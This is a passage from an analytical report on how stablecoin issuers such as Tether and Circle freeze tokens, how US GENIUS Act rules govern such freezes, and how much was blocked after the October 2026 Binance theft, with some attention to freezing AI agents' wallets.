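Bitquery concludes that Tether's success depends almost entirely on its speed. The Tron figures fit that conclusion, but on Ethereum the share of money already gone by the time of the freeze hardly changes between the second week and the sixth month. An older address has also had more time to spend money in ordinary ways. If a shop took payments for three years and then received stolen funds, nearly everything it ever received would be gone by the time of the freeze, however fast Tether acted. Bitquery acknowledges that its figures include ordinary spending. It also warns against totalling the figures for all frozen addresses, because ten addresses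 account for 29.4% of all the money received on Ethereum, and the median frozen address there had sent nothing out.

The table is more useful for showing what a wallet holds when it is frozen. Only about a fifth of the freezes in 2026 came within a week of the first payment. An agent that spends its income on computing as it arrives would have little left in its wallet after a month, whether or not it was trying to hide anything, while an agent that saves would have much more to lose.

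Tether has frozen all 180 Ethereum and Tron addresses that Bitquery matched exactly to OFAC's sanctions list. Bitquery couldn't establish how quickly Tether froze them, because OFAC publishes the date it sanctioned a person or organization but not the date it added each address.

Tether can take months to freeze an address even when it is known. Minority staff of a US Senate subcommittee examined 39 addresses and reported that more than $34.6 million in USDT left after a June 2023 notice became public. Tether froze the remaining 34 addresses in March 2024. In ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable*, Erin West, a former prosecutor who founded the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock, argues that Tether should also have frozen an address of Huione, a payment service that authorities had flagged for money laundering.

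In response to criticism over Iran-linked funds, Tether says it froze 99% of the addresses in a report by Senator Richard Blumenthal before the analytics firm Chainalysis labelled them as Iranian. This answers only part of the criticism, because most of the money could have left the addresses before Tether froze them.

### How much Tether freezes, and from whom

In 2025 Tether froze 4,163 addresses holding $1.26 billion on Ethereum and Tron, according to BlockSec. Bitquery separately counted 4,166 freezes that year. BlockSec removed three repeat freezes from its data, which would explain the difference, so the count appears reliable.

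Of the frozen addresses, 275 (6.6%) held 75.2% of the value, while 1,404 (33.7%) were empty when Tether froze them. BlockSec explains that the money had already left these empty wallets and that freezing them prevents further use. That is a small gain, since anyone can create a new address for free.

Another 437 addresses held something but less than $1,000, the range where an agent making x402 payments would fall. Tether evidently does freeze wallets this small, but more likely as part of a larger case, as in the freeze of 796 wallets, than by looking for them one at a time. Before Tether froze an agent's wallet, someone would have to connect its address with an investigation.

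Tether destroyed $698 million in frozen tokens in 2025, equal to 55.6% of the amount it froze that year. Some of the destroyed money had been frozen earlier, including $87.5 million in 2023, so the ratio doesn't show what happened to the addresses frozen in 2025. BlockSec concluded from it in its first report that more than half of frozen money was eventually destroyed, but withdrew that conclusion in its 2026 guide.

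Of those 4,163 addresses, Tether released 150 (3.6%) by the end of the year. The median wait was 18.2 days, but that covers only the quick cases, since an address frozen in October could show a wait of at most three months. Since 2017, Bitquery counted 1,303 releases among 11,045 addresses (11.8%), with a median wait of 386 days on Ethereum and 49 on Tron. DailyCoin, using BlockSec's tracker, found only 744 releases among 9,856 addresses. The counts end at different dates, but that explains at most part of the gap, because BlockSec recorded only 14 releases in June 2026.

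Releases may also have become rarer on Ethereum. The analytics company BitOK found that Tether later released 19% of the USDT it froze there between May 2024 and May 2025, but only 1.2% of what it froze in the following year. There has been less time for the more recently frozen USDT to be released, so the real drop is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

Labelling firms had flagged only four of the 1,303 released addresses as illicit, so Bitquery calls them a "false-positive population", meaning people whom Tether froze by mistake. But the same firms had flagged only about 5% of the addresses that remain frozen, so the lack of a label is weak evidence about either group. Some releases surely correct mistakes, and others may follow a settlement or a closed investigation.

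The amount Tether has frozen is growing quickly. It froze about $1.66 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, including $344 million at two addresses linked to Iran's central bank. By early November Tether put its running total at more than 7 billion USDT, up from $2.9 billion in mid-2025. The new total includes over $1.5 billion frozen after the theft from the exchange Binance. Bitquery's count of $5.85 billion in August plus the Binance freeze comes to about $7.4 billion, which is consistent with Tether's figure.

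Many of these numbers come from BlockSec and AMLBot, which sell services that screen addresses for risk and are likely to gain customers when readers worry about freezes. BlockSec's report on 2025 opens with the warning "Your USDT Can Be Frozen" and later recommends the company's own software. Anyone can check the counts against the events in Tether's contract, and Bitquery's match with BlockSec is some evidence that they are right. The firms' accounts of why Tether froze an address, or how likely an ordinary user is to be caught, deserve more doubt because the blockchain doesn't record the reasons for a freeze.

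### Circle freezes less, and keeps tokens where they are

| | Tether (USDT) | Circle (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes on Ethereum up to August 2026 (Bitquery) | 3,068 | 808 |
| Share of those later reversed (Bitquery) | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Addresses frozen in 2023–2025, Ethereum and Tron (AMLBot) | 7,268 | 372 |
| Value frozen in 2023–2025 (AMLBot) | $3.29 billion | $109 million |
| Burn and reissue | Yes | No |
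| Can a blocked address receive the token? | Yes | No |

AMLBot's Tether-to-Circle ratio is about 20 to 1, much wider than Bitquery's ratio of about 4 to 1, mainly because AMLBot includes Tron, where Tether does most of its freezing. Tether also has more tokens in circulation, but Circle still freezes far less often on the one blockchain where the two can be compared directly.

The gap reflects different policies as well as different markets. According to COINTURK NEWS's summary of AMLBot's findings, Circle generally waits for a legal trigger and doesn't destroy and reissue tokens, so frozen USDC stays at the address until legal approval comes. Tether freezes more readily, which has exposed it to lawsuits from holders. Bitquery doesn't explain why Circle reverses more of its freezes. Circle may make more mistakes, or court orders may expire.

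The evidence on Circle's speed comes from individual cases. *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that critics blamed Circle in April 2026 for not freezing money that hackers had stolen from the trading platform Drift. Tether, Circle's main rival, then provided funding to Drift. After the Binance theft in October, both companies froze tokens within hours, Daodu reports. Circle can evidently act quickly in a very large, undisputed case, but that is a poor guide to how it would treat a small or doubtful one.

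x402 payments are usually in USDC, so an agent most probably holds Circle's stablecoin. Circle freezes tokens less often than Tether and tends to wait for legal instructions. If no wallet provider can refuse to sign the agent's transactions, someone who wants to stop them has to persuade Circle to freeze the tokens.

### Stablecoins without a freeze

Some stablecoins have no company that can block an address. Users create DAI by locking up other assets in smart contracts, and its token contract has no blacklist and can't be upgraded. LUSD, which the Liquity program issues against ether, has no blacklist either, and its contracts can't be changed. USDS, the successor to DAI, launched in 2024 without a freeze function, but its contract can be upgraded, so the people who vote on its rules could add one.

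An assessor should therefore look up each token by name rather than assume that every dollar-pegged token can be frozen. Like ether, DAI in a self-custodied wallet cannot be frozen to comply with a blocking order. DAI's reserves have included large amounts of USDC, which Circle could freeze at the reserve's address, but that would harm every DAI holder, so it is a poor way to stop one agent.

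## Who can order a freeze, and how a frozen holder can contest it

Issuers of tokens with a freeze function, such as USDC and USDT, may freeze them on their own decision or in response to a police request, a sanctions listing or a binding order. The reason for the freeze determines whom the holder has to approach for a release.

### Four grounds for a freeze

An issuer can freeze an address on its own initiative, under the terms it sets for its token. Tether does so when its monitoring connects a wallet with illicit money, even if the owner has done nothing wrong. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by EMM Legal, a law firm that offers to represent frozen holders, gives the example of a fund or company treasury that received USDT from a tainted address.

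Police can ask an issuer for a freeze without going to court. These requests are not binding, but Tether works with more than 340 agencies in 65 countries, according to EMM Legal, and the requests often come before formal proceedings begin.

OFAC issues sanctions listings, which name a person or organisation and may include its blockchain addresses. Everyone under US jurisdiction must then block that party's property, within limits an appeals court set in the case of the mixer Tornado Cash. Circle must comply because it is a US company, while Tether complies as a matter of policy.

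A court, or an agency with the legal power, can also order a freeze. An issuer within its jurisdiction must then obey or challenge the order.

| Ground | Does Tether act on it? | Does Circle act on it? | Where the holder can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer's own decision | Yes | Seldom | With the issuer, or by suing it |
| Informal police request | Yes | Generally not | With the issuer and the police |
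| Sanctions listing | Yes | Yes | With OFAC, then in a US court |
| Court or agency order | Yes | Yes | With the court or agency |

The first two entries for Circle are based on outside accounts of its practice, and Circle's quick freezes after the Binance theft may be an exception to the practice they describe.

Holders often can't tell which ground applies because Tether publishes no reasons, and a freeze may have more than one ground. EMM Legal notes that Tether froze more than $344 million in April 2026 in coordination with both OFAC and US law enforcement. The firm therefore advises holders to find out the source of a freeze first, since complaining to Tether may achieve little if a court order binds it.

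### What counts as a lawful order

The *GENIUS Act*, which became US law on 18 July 2025, sets rules for "payment stablecoins", tokens that people use for payment and that an issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of money. USDC and USDT fit this definition. DAI probably doesn't, because no company owes its holders money. For tokens outside the definition, Congress only ordered a Treasury study.

A "lawful order" under the Act must meet five conditions:

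1. It is a final and valid order, writ or other requirement under federal law.
2. It comes from a court of competent jurisdiction, or from a federal agency acting within its statutory powers.
3. It requires the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of tokens that the issuer created.
4. It specifies the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity".
5. It is subject to judicial or administrative review or appeal, as other law provides.

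An email from a detective or a request from a foreign police force doesn't meet the definition. A state court order based purely on state law also appears to fall outside it, although it may bind the issuer for other reasons.

The fourth condition is easy to meet for a single wallet, because its address is unique and public. Mondaq's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act's Requirements* interprets the standard to mean that a token or wallet must be frozen only if the issuer can identify it with reasonable particularity, a limit that may also protect the issuer from liability. An order against "all tokens controlled by" a certain agent would probably be too vague, since Circle couldn't tell which addresses it covered. USDC has no serial numbers, so in practice an order has to name an address, and it may miss tokens the holder has since sent elsewhere.

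The right to review gives holders limited protection, because review can come after the freeze and the definition of a lawful order does not require notice or a hearing beforehand. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) gives a seizure warrant as an example of a lawful order. A judge normally issues such a warrant on the government's evidence alone.

Under the Act, a company may issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technology to comply with any lawful order and does comply. Such an order may require the issuer to burn tokens, so the Act could change how Circle treats frozen USDC, which it does not currently burn. Circle can upgrade its contract, so it could presumably add a way to do this.

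Issuers must also be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law. This duty is separate from the one about lawful orders, so it can apply without a court ruling, as with a sanctions listing. The Treasury must try to coordinate with issuers before it blocks a foreign person's property, to shorten the gap between the listing and the freeze, but it doesn't have to notify them.

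The definition covers what an issuer must obey but does not stop it from freezing for other reasons, so Tether's informal cooperation with the police can continue.

### Pressure on issuers outside the United States

Tether is based in El Salvador, which makes it a foreign issuer under the Act. US exchanges and other crypto businesses may offer a foreign issuer's token only if the issuer can comply with lawful orders and does so.

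When the Treasury finds that an issuer has ignored an order, it may declare the issuer noncompliant and notify it in writing. The issuer then has 30 days to comply. If it doesn't, the Treasury publishes its finding and bans crypto businesses from helping people in the US trade the token, starting 30 days later. The ban therefore takes effect at least 60 days after the notice. A business that knowingly breaks it faces up to $100,000 per violation per day, and an issuer that keeps offering the token in the US faces up to $1 million. This gives Tether a strong reason to keep cooperating, but the process is much too slow to stop a particular transfer.

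From 18 July 2028, a stricter rule lets crypto businesses sell people in the US only tokens from issuers that US regulators have approved, or from foreign issuers that qualify for an exception. To qualify, a foreign issuer needs a home regulator whose rules the Treasury considers comparable, registration with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, a US bank regulator), and enough reserves in the US to serve its US customers. It must also accept US jurisdiction over enforcement of the Act. If Tether failed to qualify, it would lose US exchanges as a market, and US authorities would lose some of their influence over when Tether freezes tokens.

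Congress exempted direct transfers between two individuals and transactions through a wallet that helps an individual keep their own crypto. The exemptions apply only to the restrictions on issuing and selling stablecoins. They don't protect a self-custodied wallet from a freeze, whether a person or an agent uses it.

### Which rules are final

The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. The Act sets its effective date as 18 months after enactment or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue any final regulations, whichever comes first. The OCC issued a final rule on 21 October 2026, so the 120-day period ends on 18 February 2027, after the 18-month date. Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) also gives 18 January and adds that certain restrictions on foreign tokens begin then too.

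| Subject | Agency | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves, redemption, licensing | OCC | Final |
| Freezing, lawful orders, sanctions programmes | FinCEN (the Treasury's financial crime unit) and OFAC | Proposed |
| Identity checks by issuers | FinCEN and bank regulators | Proposed |
| Issue and sale of stablecoins, including foreign ones | Treasury | Proposed |
| Issuers under other bank regulators | Federal Reserve, FDIC, NCUA | Proposed |

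The rule that matters most for freezes is still unfinished. The OCC left anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties to a separate rule (National Law Review, *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*), and Arnold & Porter's *Implementing The GENIUS Act* (2026) still described them as reserved on 27 November. A final version may be close, since *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* (Keely, 2026) reported on 19 November that the Treasury had sent rules on anti-money-laundering standards for final approval. The GENIUS Act's own duties apply from January 2027.

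### What issuers must do about strangers' wallets

The proposed rules distinguish the primary market, where an issuer creates and redeems tokens for its own customers, from the secondary market, where everyone else transfers them. Nearly all agents with USDC are in the secondary market, since an agent can receive and spend the token without dealing with Circle.

Under a proposed US rule, stablecoin issuers would have to identify only their direct customers. In June 2026 FinCEN and the bank regulators provisionally rejected a "global" duty to check everyone who holds the token, which they considered unfeasible (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). According to the law firm Sidley, issuers would also not have to monitor or file suspicious-activity reports on transfers between people who are not their customers. Mayer Brown (2026) thinks regulators may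 still informally expect issuers to report suspicious activity they happen to notice.

The proposed duty to freeze would extend to third parties' wallets, which Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* calls one of the proposal's most consequential features. It would cover smart-contract transactions and, for example, tokens held by a third party and targeted by a federal warrant. The proposal would let issuers choose how to carry out the duty, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), and its drafters mainly have OFAC sanctions in mind. *OFAC genius rule*, a published comment on OFAC's part of the proposal, says that part would create no new sanctions prohibitions, only compliance programmes for existing ones.

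An issuer would thus have to act when someone identifies an address, but wouldn't have to search for one. That would leave attribution of an agent's wallet to victims, police and analytics firms. On 5 October 2026 FinCEN withdrew an older proposed rule on certain transactions with self-custodied wallets, which regulators call "unhosted", according to Friling Law's *Weekly Regulatory Update* (2026). Exchanges may end up with more responsibility, since an August proposal would extend liability under the Act to them, according to Sanneh's *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (2026).

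### A freeze needs an address, and an objection needs a person

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't own property, sign a contract or go to court in its own right. The stablecoins it controls can still be frozen, because an issuer needs only an address to carry out a freeze, and a lawful order under the GENIUS Act names tokens or accounts, not their holder.

Sanctions are a partial exception because OFAC lists persons, organisations and their property. OFAC could list an agent's operator along with the agent's wallet, but an agent with no known operator would be harder to fit into that scheme.

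Someone who wants frozen tokens back has to identify themselves. The GENIUS Act defines a "person" as an individual or a business entity, incorporated or not, which leaves out software. EMM Legal expects a successful challenge to Tether to need documents showing where the money came from, an explanation of what the transactions were for, confirmation of who ultimately owns the money (the beneficial owner), and evidence that the wallet was near flagged activity but not part of it.

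An agent could produce some of this, since its payments are on the blockchain and its logs may show what it bought and why. Other parts would be difficult, because x402 sellers don't require accounts and the agent may have no record of who paid it. It also can't name a beneficial owner if nobody claims to be one.

How hard it is to contest a freeze depends partly on who holds the agent's key. If a wallet company keeps it, the company probably knows the owner, who can write to Tether like any other customer. A developer who sealed the key in secure hardware may prefer to stay silent, because claiming the money also means admitting a connection to whatever the agent did. US prosecutors can bring a civil forfeiture case against the property itself, and anyone who objects must identify themselves and state their interest. If nobody does, the government can win by default. Stablecoins held by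 an agent whose key is sealed may therefore be easier to take than a person's, once an outsider has found them.

### Getting a freeze lifted

EMM Legal recommends that holders immediately preserve their records and contact Tether, as well as the police force if it asked for the freeze. If that fails, a holder can claim ownership in court or seek an urgent injunction to stop Tether from burning the tokens. Speed matters because once the tokens are burned, the holder can only claim compensation, which is harder to win. EMM Legal warns that the time before a burn can be short, although it can also exceed a year.

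The claim in the firm's guide that Tether has removed only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses "ever" matches BlockSec's figure for 2025 alone. Bitquery's count since 2017 gives a removal rate about three times higher, though still low. Some of the holders whose addresses stayed blacklisted were presumably criminals who never contested the freeze.

Lawsuits are realistic mainly for large sums. Two Thai businessmen are in dispute over $42.4 million in frozen stablecoins, and the company Conduit is in dispute over $2.76 million. Amounts like these can justify hiring lawyers in several countries, but if an agent's wallet holds $140, a lawyer's first letter would cost its owner more than that.

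In October 2026 an issuer froze the vaults of THORChain, a network for exchanging coins between blockchains, and released them within hours. Such vaults pool many users' money, so a freeze affects people who have nothing to do with the suspected transfer. The release was unusually quick. Holders whose tokens Tether releases typically wait weeks or, on Ethereum, about a year. An issuer can evidently correct a mistake quickly when it is obvious and affects many people at once, but an individual holder has to persuade the issuer that there was a mistake.

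### The dispute over Iran-linked USDT

Tether also faces criticism for freezing too little. On 28 September 2026, Democratic staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on USDT in Iran-linked wallets. According to CoinGape's *Tether CEO Claims Wallet Freezes Cut Iran-Linked Stablecoin Volumes by 94%*, the staff found that 84% of 846 flagged wallets dealt almost exclusively in USDT, and called the token a "significant financial lifeline" for Iran's shadow banking network. CoinGape also reports that Iran's central bank had accumulated $507 million in USDT to support its currency.

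Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, replied on 19 October that Tether's freezes had cut Iran-linked transaction volumes by 94% since 2023. He said Tether froze the relevant addresses an average of four weeks before OFAC listed them. Tether has frozen about $550 million in Iran-linked USDT in 2026, including $130 million in July.

Both sides' figures can be correct, because the Senate staff counted wallets by the token they used, while Ardoino described a change in the amount of money moving. Iranian users could be moving far less money than in 2023 and still be using mostly USDT.

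To support Ardoino, CoinGape cites TRM Labs data in which USDT's share of the volume in Iran-linked wallets fell from 67% in 2025 to 14% by August 2026. The data are weaker support than they look. The share can fall because users switch to other tokens, which would be a success for Tether but not necessarily a loss for Iran. TRM also runs the T3 Financial Crime Unit with Tether, so it isn't a disinterested source. And any such figure covers only wallets that analysts have already linked to Iran. Users who open new addresses drop out of the count until someone identifies them, so part of the 94% may be money that analysts have lost track of.

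The average lead of four weeks supports Tether's claim that it doesn't just wait for official lists. But Tether also coordinates with OFAC, so it may sometimes know which addresses the government is about to name. The average can also hide slow cases, such as the addresses that Tether left unfrozen for months after the 2023 notice.

If Ardoino is right, Tether made most of these freezes when no listing existed, so it relied on its own judgement or an informal request. Had it waited for a formal order, holders would have had at least four more weeks, on average, to move the money.

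### Fast freezes or a court order first

That delay is the main argument for informal freezes. Formal requests for legal help between countries take even longer. Stolen stablecoins can pass through several wallets in an hour, and on Tron most of the money had already left by the time Tether froze an address, even in the fastest cases. A wrongly frozen holder can also get the tokens back, while a payment to a thief usually can't be reversed.

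That last comparison holds only if releases are reasonably quick and Tether hasn't burned the tokens. A year without access to its money can ruin a business that did nothing wrong. EMM Legal lists missed settlements, demands for more collateral and defaults among the consequences for funds and trading firms. No independent person checks the evidence before an informal freeze, and police forces in 65 countries differ in how independent they are of their governments. An official could ask for a freeze on a political opponent's wallet without a judge seeing the request.

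The Blockchain Association, a crypto trade group, accepts that issuers should be able to freeze, seize and burn tokens under a lawful order, including in the secondary market. It asks the Treasury to spell out the legal process that must come before such an order. That would help issuers decide which legal demands to accept, but it wouldn't affect freezes that an issuer makes without an order.

A time limit on informal freezes would do more. If a freeze lapsed after, say, 30 days unless a court or agency confirmed it, police could still act quickly, and an innocent holder would wait weeks instead of a year. The GENIUS Act sets no such limit. The drawback is that some criminals would get their money back because an overworked police force, or one in a country with slow courts, missed the deadline. Burning tokens isn't urgent once they are frozen, so there is little reason to allow it without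 a court order.

For now, an AI agent's victim is more likely to get a quick freeze if the agent holds USDT, because a detective's request may be enough. If the agent holds USDC, a court or federal agency will usually have to act first, and few would do so over a loss of a few hundred dollars.

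## What was stopped and what was not in the Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from wallets that Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, kept connected to the internet. They took USDT, USDC, bitcoin, ether and many smaller tokens from ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. Once the money reached addresses whose keys only the thieves had, it was a self-custodied holding. The stablecoin issuers did not wait for a court before acting. The hours that followed were a test of how much outsiders can block of a holding made up of many assets while the holder is trying to move it.

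The issuers were up against skilled people. The thieves had spent at least 36 hours preparing and had tried out their code on three wallets, according to The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026). TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) and Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) attribute the theft to TraderTraitor, a hacking group that works for North Korea, and the FBI named the same group two days later. North Korea denies involvement. Elliptic, another analytics firm, found no evidence that AI agents made any of the decisions, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

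### How long the freezes took

The length of the delay depends on which event it is counted from. The National puts the first outflows at 20:05 UTC. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), an article on a small news site that reproduces TRM's timings, reports that Tether blocked the thieves' main receiving wallet at 21:01, 37 minutes after the main sweep, and that Circle followed at 21:04. The main sweep was therefore at about 20:24. Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the non-profit Security Alliance, had seen enough by 20:38 to contact Tether, according to The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack*.

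| Counted from | Time (UTC) | Minutes to Tether's main freeze | Minutes to Circle's main freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First money leaves Binance | 20:05 | 56 | 59 |
| Main sweep | about 20:24 | 37 | 40 |
| Warning to Tether | about 20:38 | 23 | 26 |

The Paypers reports Tether's claim that it froze the tokens within 30 minutes of the incident, which is true only if the incident began with the warning, 23 minutes before the freeze. For a victim, the relevant figure is the 56 minutes from the start of the theft to the freeze, because the thieves were active throughout. The 23 minutes are a fairer measure of Tether's response, since it could hardly act before it knew of the theft.

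People took 33 minutes to recognise the theft, longer than Tether took to respond to it. Tom McLouth, an analyst at Chainalysis, told The National that his firm received an automatic alert within the first hour, but that the transfers could have been Binance moving money between its own wallets. Someone had to decide to label them as stolen.

Chainalysis gives different times from TRM, with the money starting to leave at about 20:20 and the freezes starting by 21:14. Its starting time is close to the main sweep, so it may have counted from there. Its later time for the freezes is harder to explain, but TRM's times are probably better because they come with exact amounts for each order.

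Tether and Circle both froze tokens before Binance made its first public statement, about a "potential security issue", at 21:15. Circle usually waits for a legal trigger, but it acted only three minutes after Tether and said it had coordinated the freeze with law enforcement. The FBI didn't publish its list of the thieves' addresses until two days later, so the freezes in that first hour probably relied on the issuers' own judgement and informal contacts with the police.

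During the delay, according to Chainalysis, the thieves changed $325 million of stablecoins into ether in just under 20 minutes, or roughly $16 million a minute. At that rate, freezes ten minutes earlier might have kept another $160 million within the issuers' reach. Far more money stayed in the main receiving wallet, which still held 971 million USDT when Tether blocked it.

### Who blocked what

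TRM's count, as of 00:30 UTC on 30 October, covers four issuers and one committee.

| Who acted | What they blocked | When (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 971.1 million USDT in the main wallet; about 1.77 billion in all | From 21:01 |
| Circle | 823 million USDC; 1.56 million more later | From 21:04 |
| Ripple | 40.5 million RLUSD, its dollar token | 22:01 |
| World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million USD1, its dollar token | 22:10 |
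| Arbitrum's Security Council | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, the network's own token, worth about $30 million together | 00:08 |

Tether and Circle account for about 96% of the total. Among the smaller contributors, Paxos froze 1,907 of its gold-backed tokens, according to Boursorama's *Hack de Binance*.

Ripple could freeze its dollar token but not XRP, the native coin of the blockchain it is best known for. The thieves took 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million, in the first four minutes, and the coins were still at the thieves' address two days later.

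### Six totals for the same freezes

News reports in the days after the theft put the blocked amount at between $1.8 billion and $3 billion. The figures differ mostly because the counts were made at different times.

The $1.8 billion is the sum of Tether's and Circle's main freezes, at 21:01 and 21:04. Another figure, $2.38 billion, is the sum of Circle's roughly $800 million and the $1.57 billion that Tether's chief executive announced that night. Binance reported $2.54 billion at 23:35. By 00:30 TRM had counted $2.7 billion, which IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* breaks down into $2.67 billion of stablecoins and the assets that Arbitrum's council moved. The entries in the table also add up to $2.7 billion.

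On 30 October Binance raised its own figure, announcing "$3 billion frozen on-chain so far", according to Business Today's *Binance confirms $2.54 billion frozen amid potential crypto heist*. By mid-November it was using $2.85 billion, the same number as Elliptic. The $3 billion was probably the $2.85 billion rounded up.

That leaves a gap of about $150 million between TRM's count and Binance's. Binance's later figure covers money that third parties "froze or intercepted", so it may include sums that exchanges held back, as well as freezes made after 00:30. Ripple's freeze may also explain the gap. Financial Express' *Binance hack* reports that Binance's co-founder Yi He said Ripple had frozen about $200 million, five times TRM's figure for Ripple. Using her figure would bring TRM's total to about $2.86 billion, close to Binance's. The match may be a coincidence, and her figure is less likely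 to be right than TRM's, which includes an exact amount and time.

Estimates of the theft's size vary less. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) reports that TRM valued it at $6.36 billion when the transfers happened and $6.23 billion at the next day's prices. Elliptic valued it at $6.43 billion. Dividing TRM's $2.7 billion by its $6.36 billion gives a blocked share of 42%. Dividing Binance's $2.85 billion by the $6.34 billion it spent on compensating customers gives 45%.

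### The part that nobody could block

After the freezes, the thieves still had more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, which TRM valued at $2.4 billion, or 38% of what they took. The remaining fifth of the stolen funds, about $1.26 billion, was in other assets such as XRP and Solana's SOL, or in stablecoins that had been moved to where issuers could not easily freeze them.

Before the freezes, the thieves bought about 122,300 ether with stablecoins that the issuers could have frozen. This was 29% of the ether they held afterwards.

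The overall share of 42% hides two very different results, which a short formula separates:

blocked share = *s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

Here *s* is the fraction of the holding initially in freezable stablecoins, *f* is the fraction of those stablecoins that issuers blocked, and *g* is the fraction of everything else that anyone blocked.

Issuers froze $2.67 billion of stablecoins but missed roughly $680 million: the $325 million exchanged on Ethereum, about $249 million on Tron, $60 million that the thieves had pledged for a loan, and $48 million of RLUSD that they sold before Ripple acted. The thieves took about $3.35 billion in stablecoins in all, so the stablecoin share of the theft, *s*, is about 53%, and the share of those stablecoins frozen, *f*, is about 80%. Arbitrum's council blocked $30 million of the other $3 billion, so *g* is about 1%. The formula then gives 42%, which matches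 the share of the whole theft that was stopped.

The inputs are rough because several firms counted different parts of the theft. Chainalysis describes $175 million that the thieves moved to other wallets, and the estimate assumes that issuers eventually blocked it. If they didn't, *f* falls to about 76%. Either way, issuers blocked most of the funds they had the power to block, and almost none of the rest was blocked.

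The theft from Bybit, another exchange, is a useful comparison because the thieves took almost nothing that an issuer could freeze. They stole about $1.5 billion in ether tokens on 21 February 2025, according to TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* (2025), and the FBI attributed that theft to TraderTraitor too. Weeks later companies had frozen about $43 million, or 3%, according to Novaknown. A unit that Tether runs with Tron and TRM had frozen nearly $9 million by April, according to Digital Money Box's *T3 Financial Crimes Unit Freezes $9 Million Linked to Bybit Hack* (2025). Investigators later lost track of more than $1 billion.

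Novaknown concludes that the make-up of the two hauls, rather than the response, explains the difference. The formula supports this, because when *s* is close to zero the blocked share is roughly *g*, a few percent at best, however fast the issuers act. Tether and Circle may well have reacted faster in 2026 than they would have in 2025, but a faster reaction could have changed little for Bybit.

The shares also depend on the valuation date. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) shows ether at $1,579 and bitcoin at $56,270 in early December. At those prices, the coins that TRM valued at $2.4 billion were worth about $1.7 billion, while the frozen stablecoins had kept their value. The blocked share would therefore be larger if calculated in December, even though no more funds had been blocked.

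### What the threat of a freeze cost the thieves

The prospect of a freeze can also cost a holder money, even if the freeze misses them. The thieves knew that the issuers would act, so they rushed to exchange $325 million of stablecoins for ether that Chainalysis values at $285 million, a loss of 12%. According to The Straits Times' *Frantic Binance hackers created windfall for crypto traders*, they paid about $2,657 per ether when the price elsewhere was roughly $2,300. Elliptic found losses of up to 26% on some trades.

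These losses indicate how likely the thieves thought a freeze was. If a seller believes that an issuer will freeze the tokens with probability *p*, and that frozen tokens are worth nothing to them, waiting keeps 1 − *p* of the value on average, while selling at a loss *c* keeps 1 − *c*. Selling makes sense only if *p* is at least *c*. Thieves who accepted a 12% loss behaved as if the chance of a freeze was at least 12%, and the trades at a 26% loss imply at least 26%. The actual risk was higher, since issuers froze about four fifths of the stablecoins.

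Bitquery estimates that the thieves lost $119 million in total to bad prices. About a third of that, $40 million, was lost on the large swap for ether. The rest was lost on trades elsewhere, including on Tron, where the thieves paid about 11% over the market price for that network's coin. They sold RLUSD so abruptly that the token, which should be worth a dollar, briefly fell to 81 cents.

None of the $119 million went back to Binance. Arbitrage traders and their bots collected about half, and the operators who assemble and approve Ethereum's blocks received $29.5 million. The threat of a freeze made the theft less profitable, but the $119 million this cost the thieves was less than 2% of what they took. The freezes themselves cost them more than twenty times as much.

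### Switches held by committees

Arbitrum's Security Council blocked the 8,426 ether in the table by temporarily changing one of the network's contracts on Ethereum, which let it move the assets to a holding address without the thieves' signature. The council acted at 00:08, three hours after Tether.

With this power, the council could move anyone's ether on Arbitrum, so an assessor should count ether there as reachable in an emergency of this size. The thieves held fifty times as much ether elsewhere, mostly out of the council's reach.

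The thieves put up 60 million stolen USDT as security for a loan on Aave, a lending program. Aave's risk managers then froze 292 reserves, each the pool for one asset on one network. According to Boursorama, this prevented new deposits and loans but let users withdraw money and repay debts. By 30 October, The Block had reported that all of Aave's markets were open again.

Aave's switch therefore applied to its markets, not to an address. It may have kept the thieves from borrowing more, but it did not reverse their existing loan, and no other user could take out a new loan in the meantime. Committees can use a switch this blunt for a day after the largest theft on record, but they would hardly do so over a stolen $1,000.

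THORChain, the network for exchanging coins between blockchains, has a similar switch but didn't use it to stop the thieves. The FBI asked the operators of THORChain's computers to block transactions tied to the theft. A co-founder, Chad Barraford, answered that the operators had no information that wasn't already public, and didn't commit them to blocking anything, according to The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026). Meanwhile, a mistaken double refund of 10 ether set off an emergency pause that stopped most trading for everybody, including the thieves. THORChain can evidently stop trading, but its operators seem unwilling to do so on request, and a pause can't single out one address.

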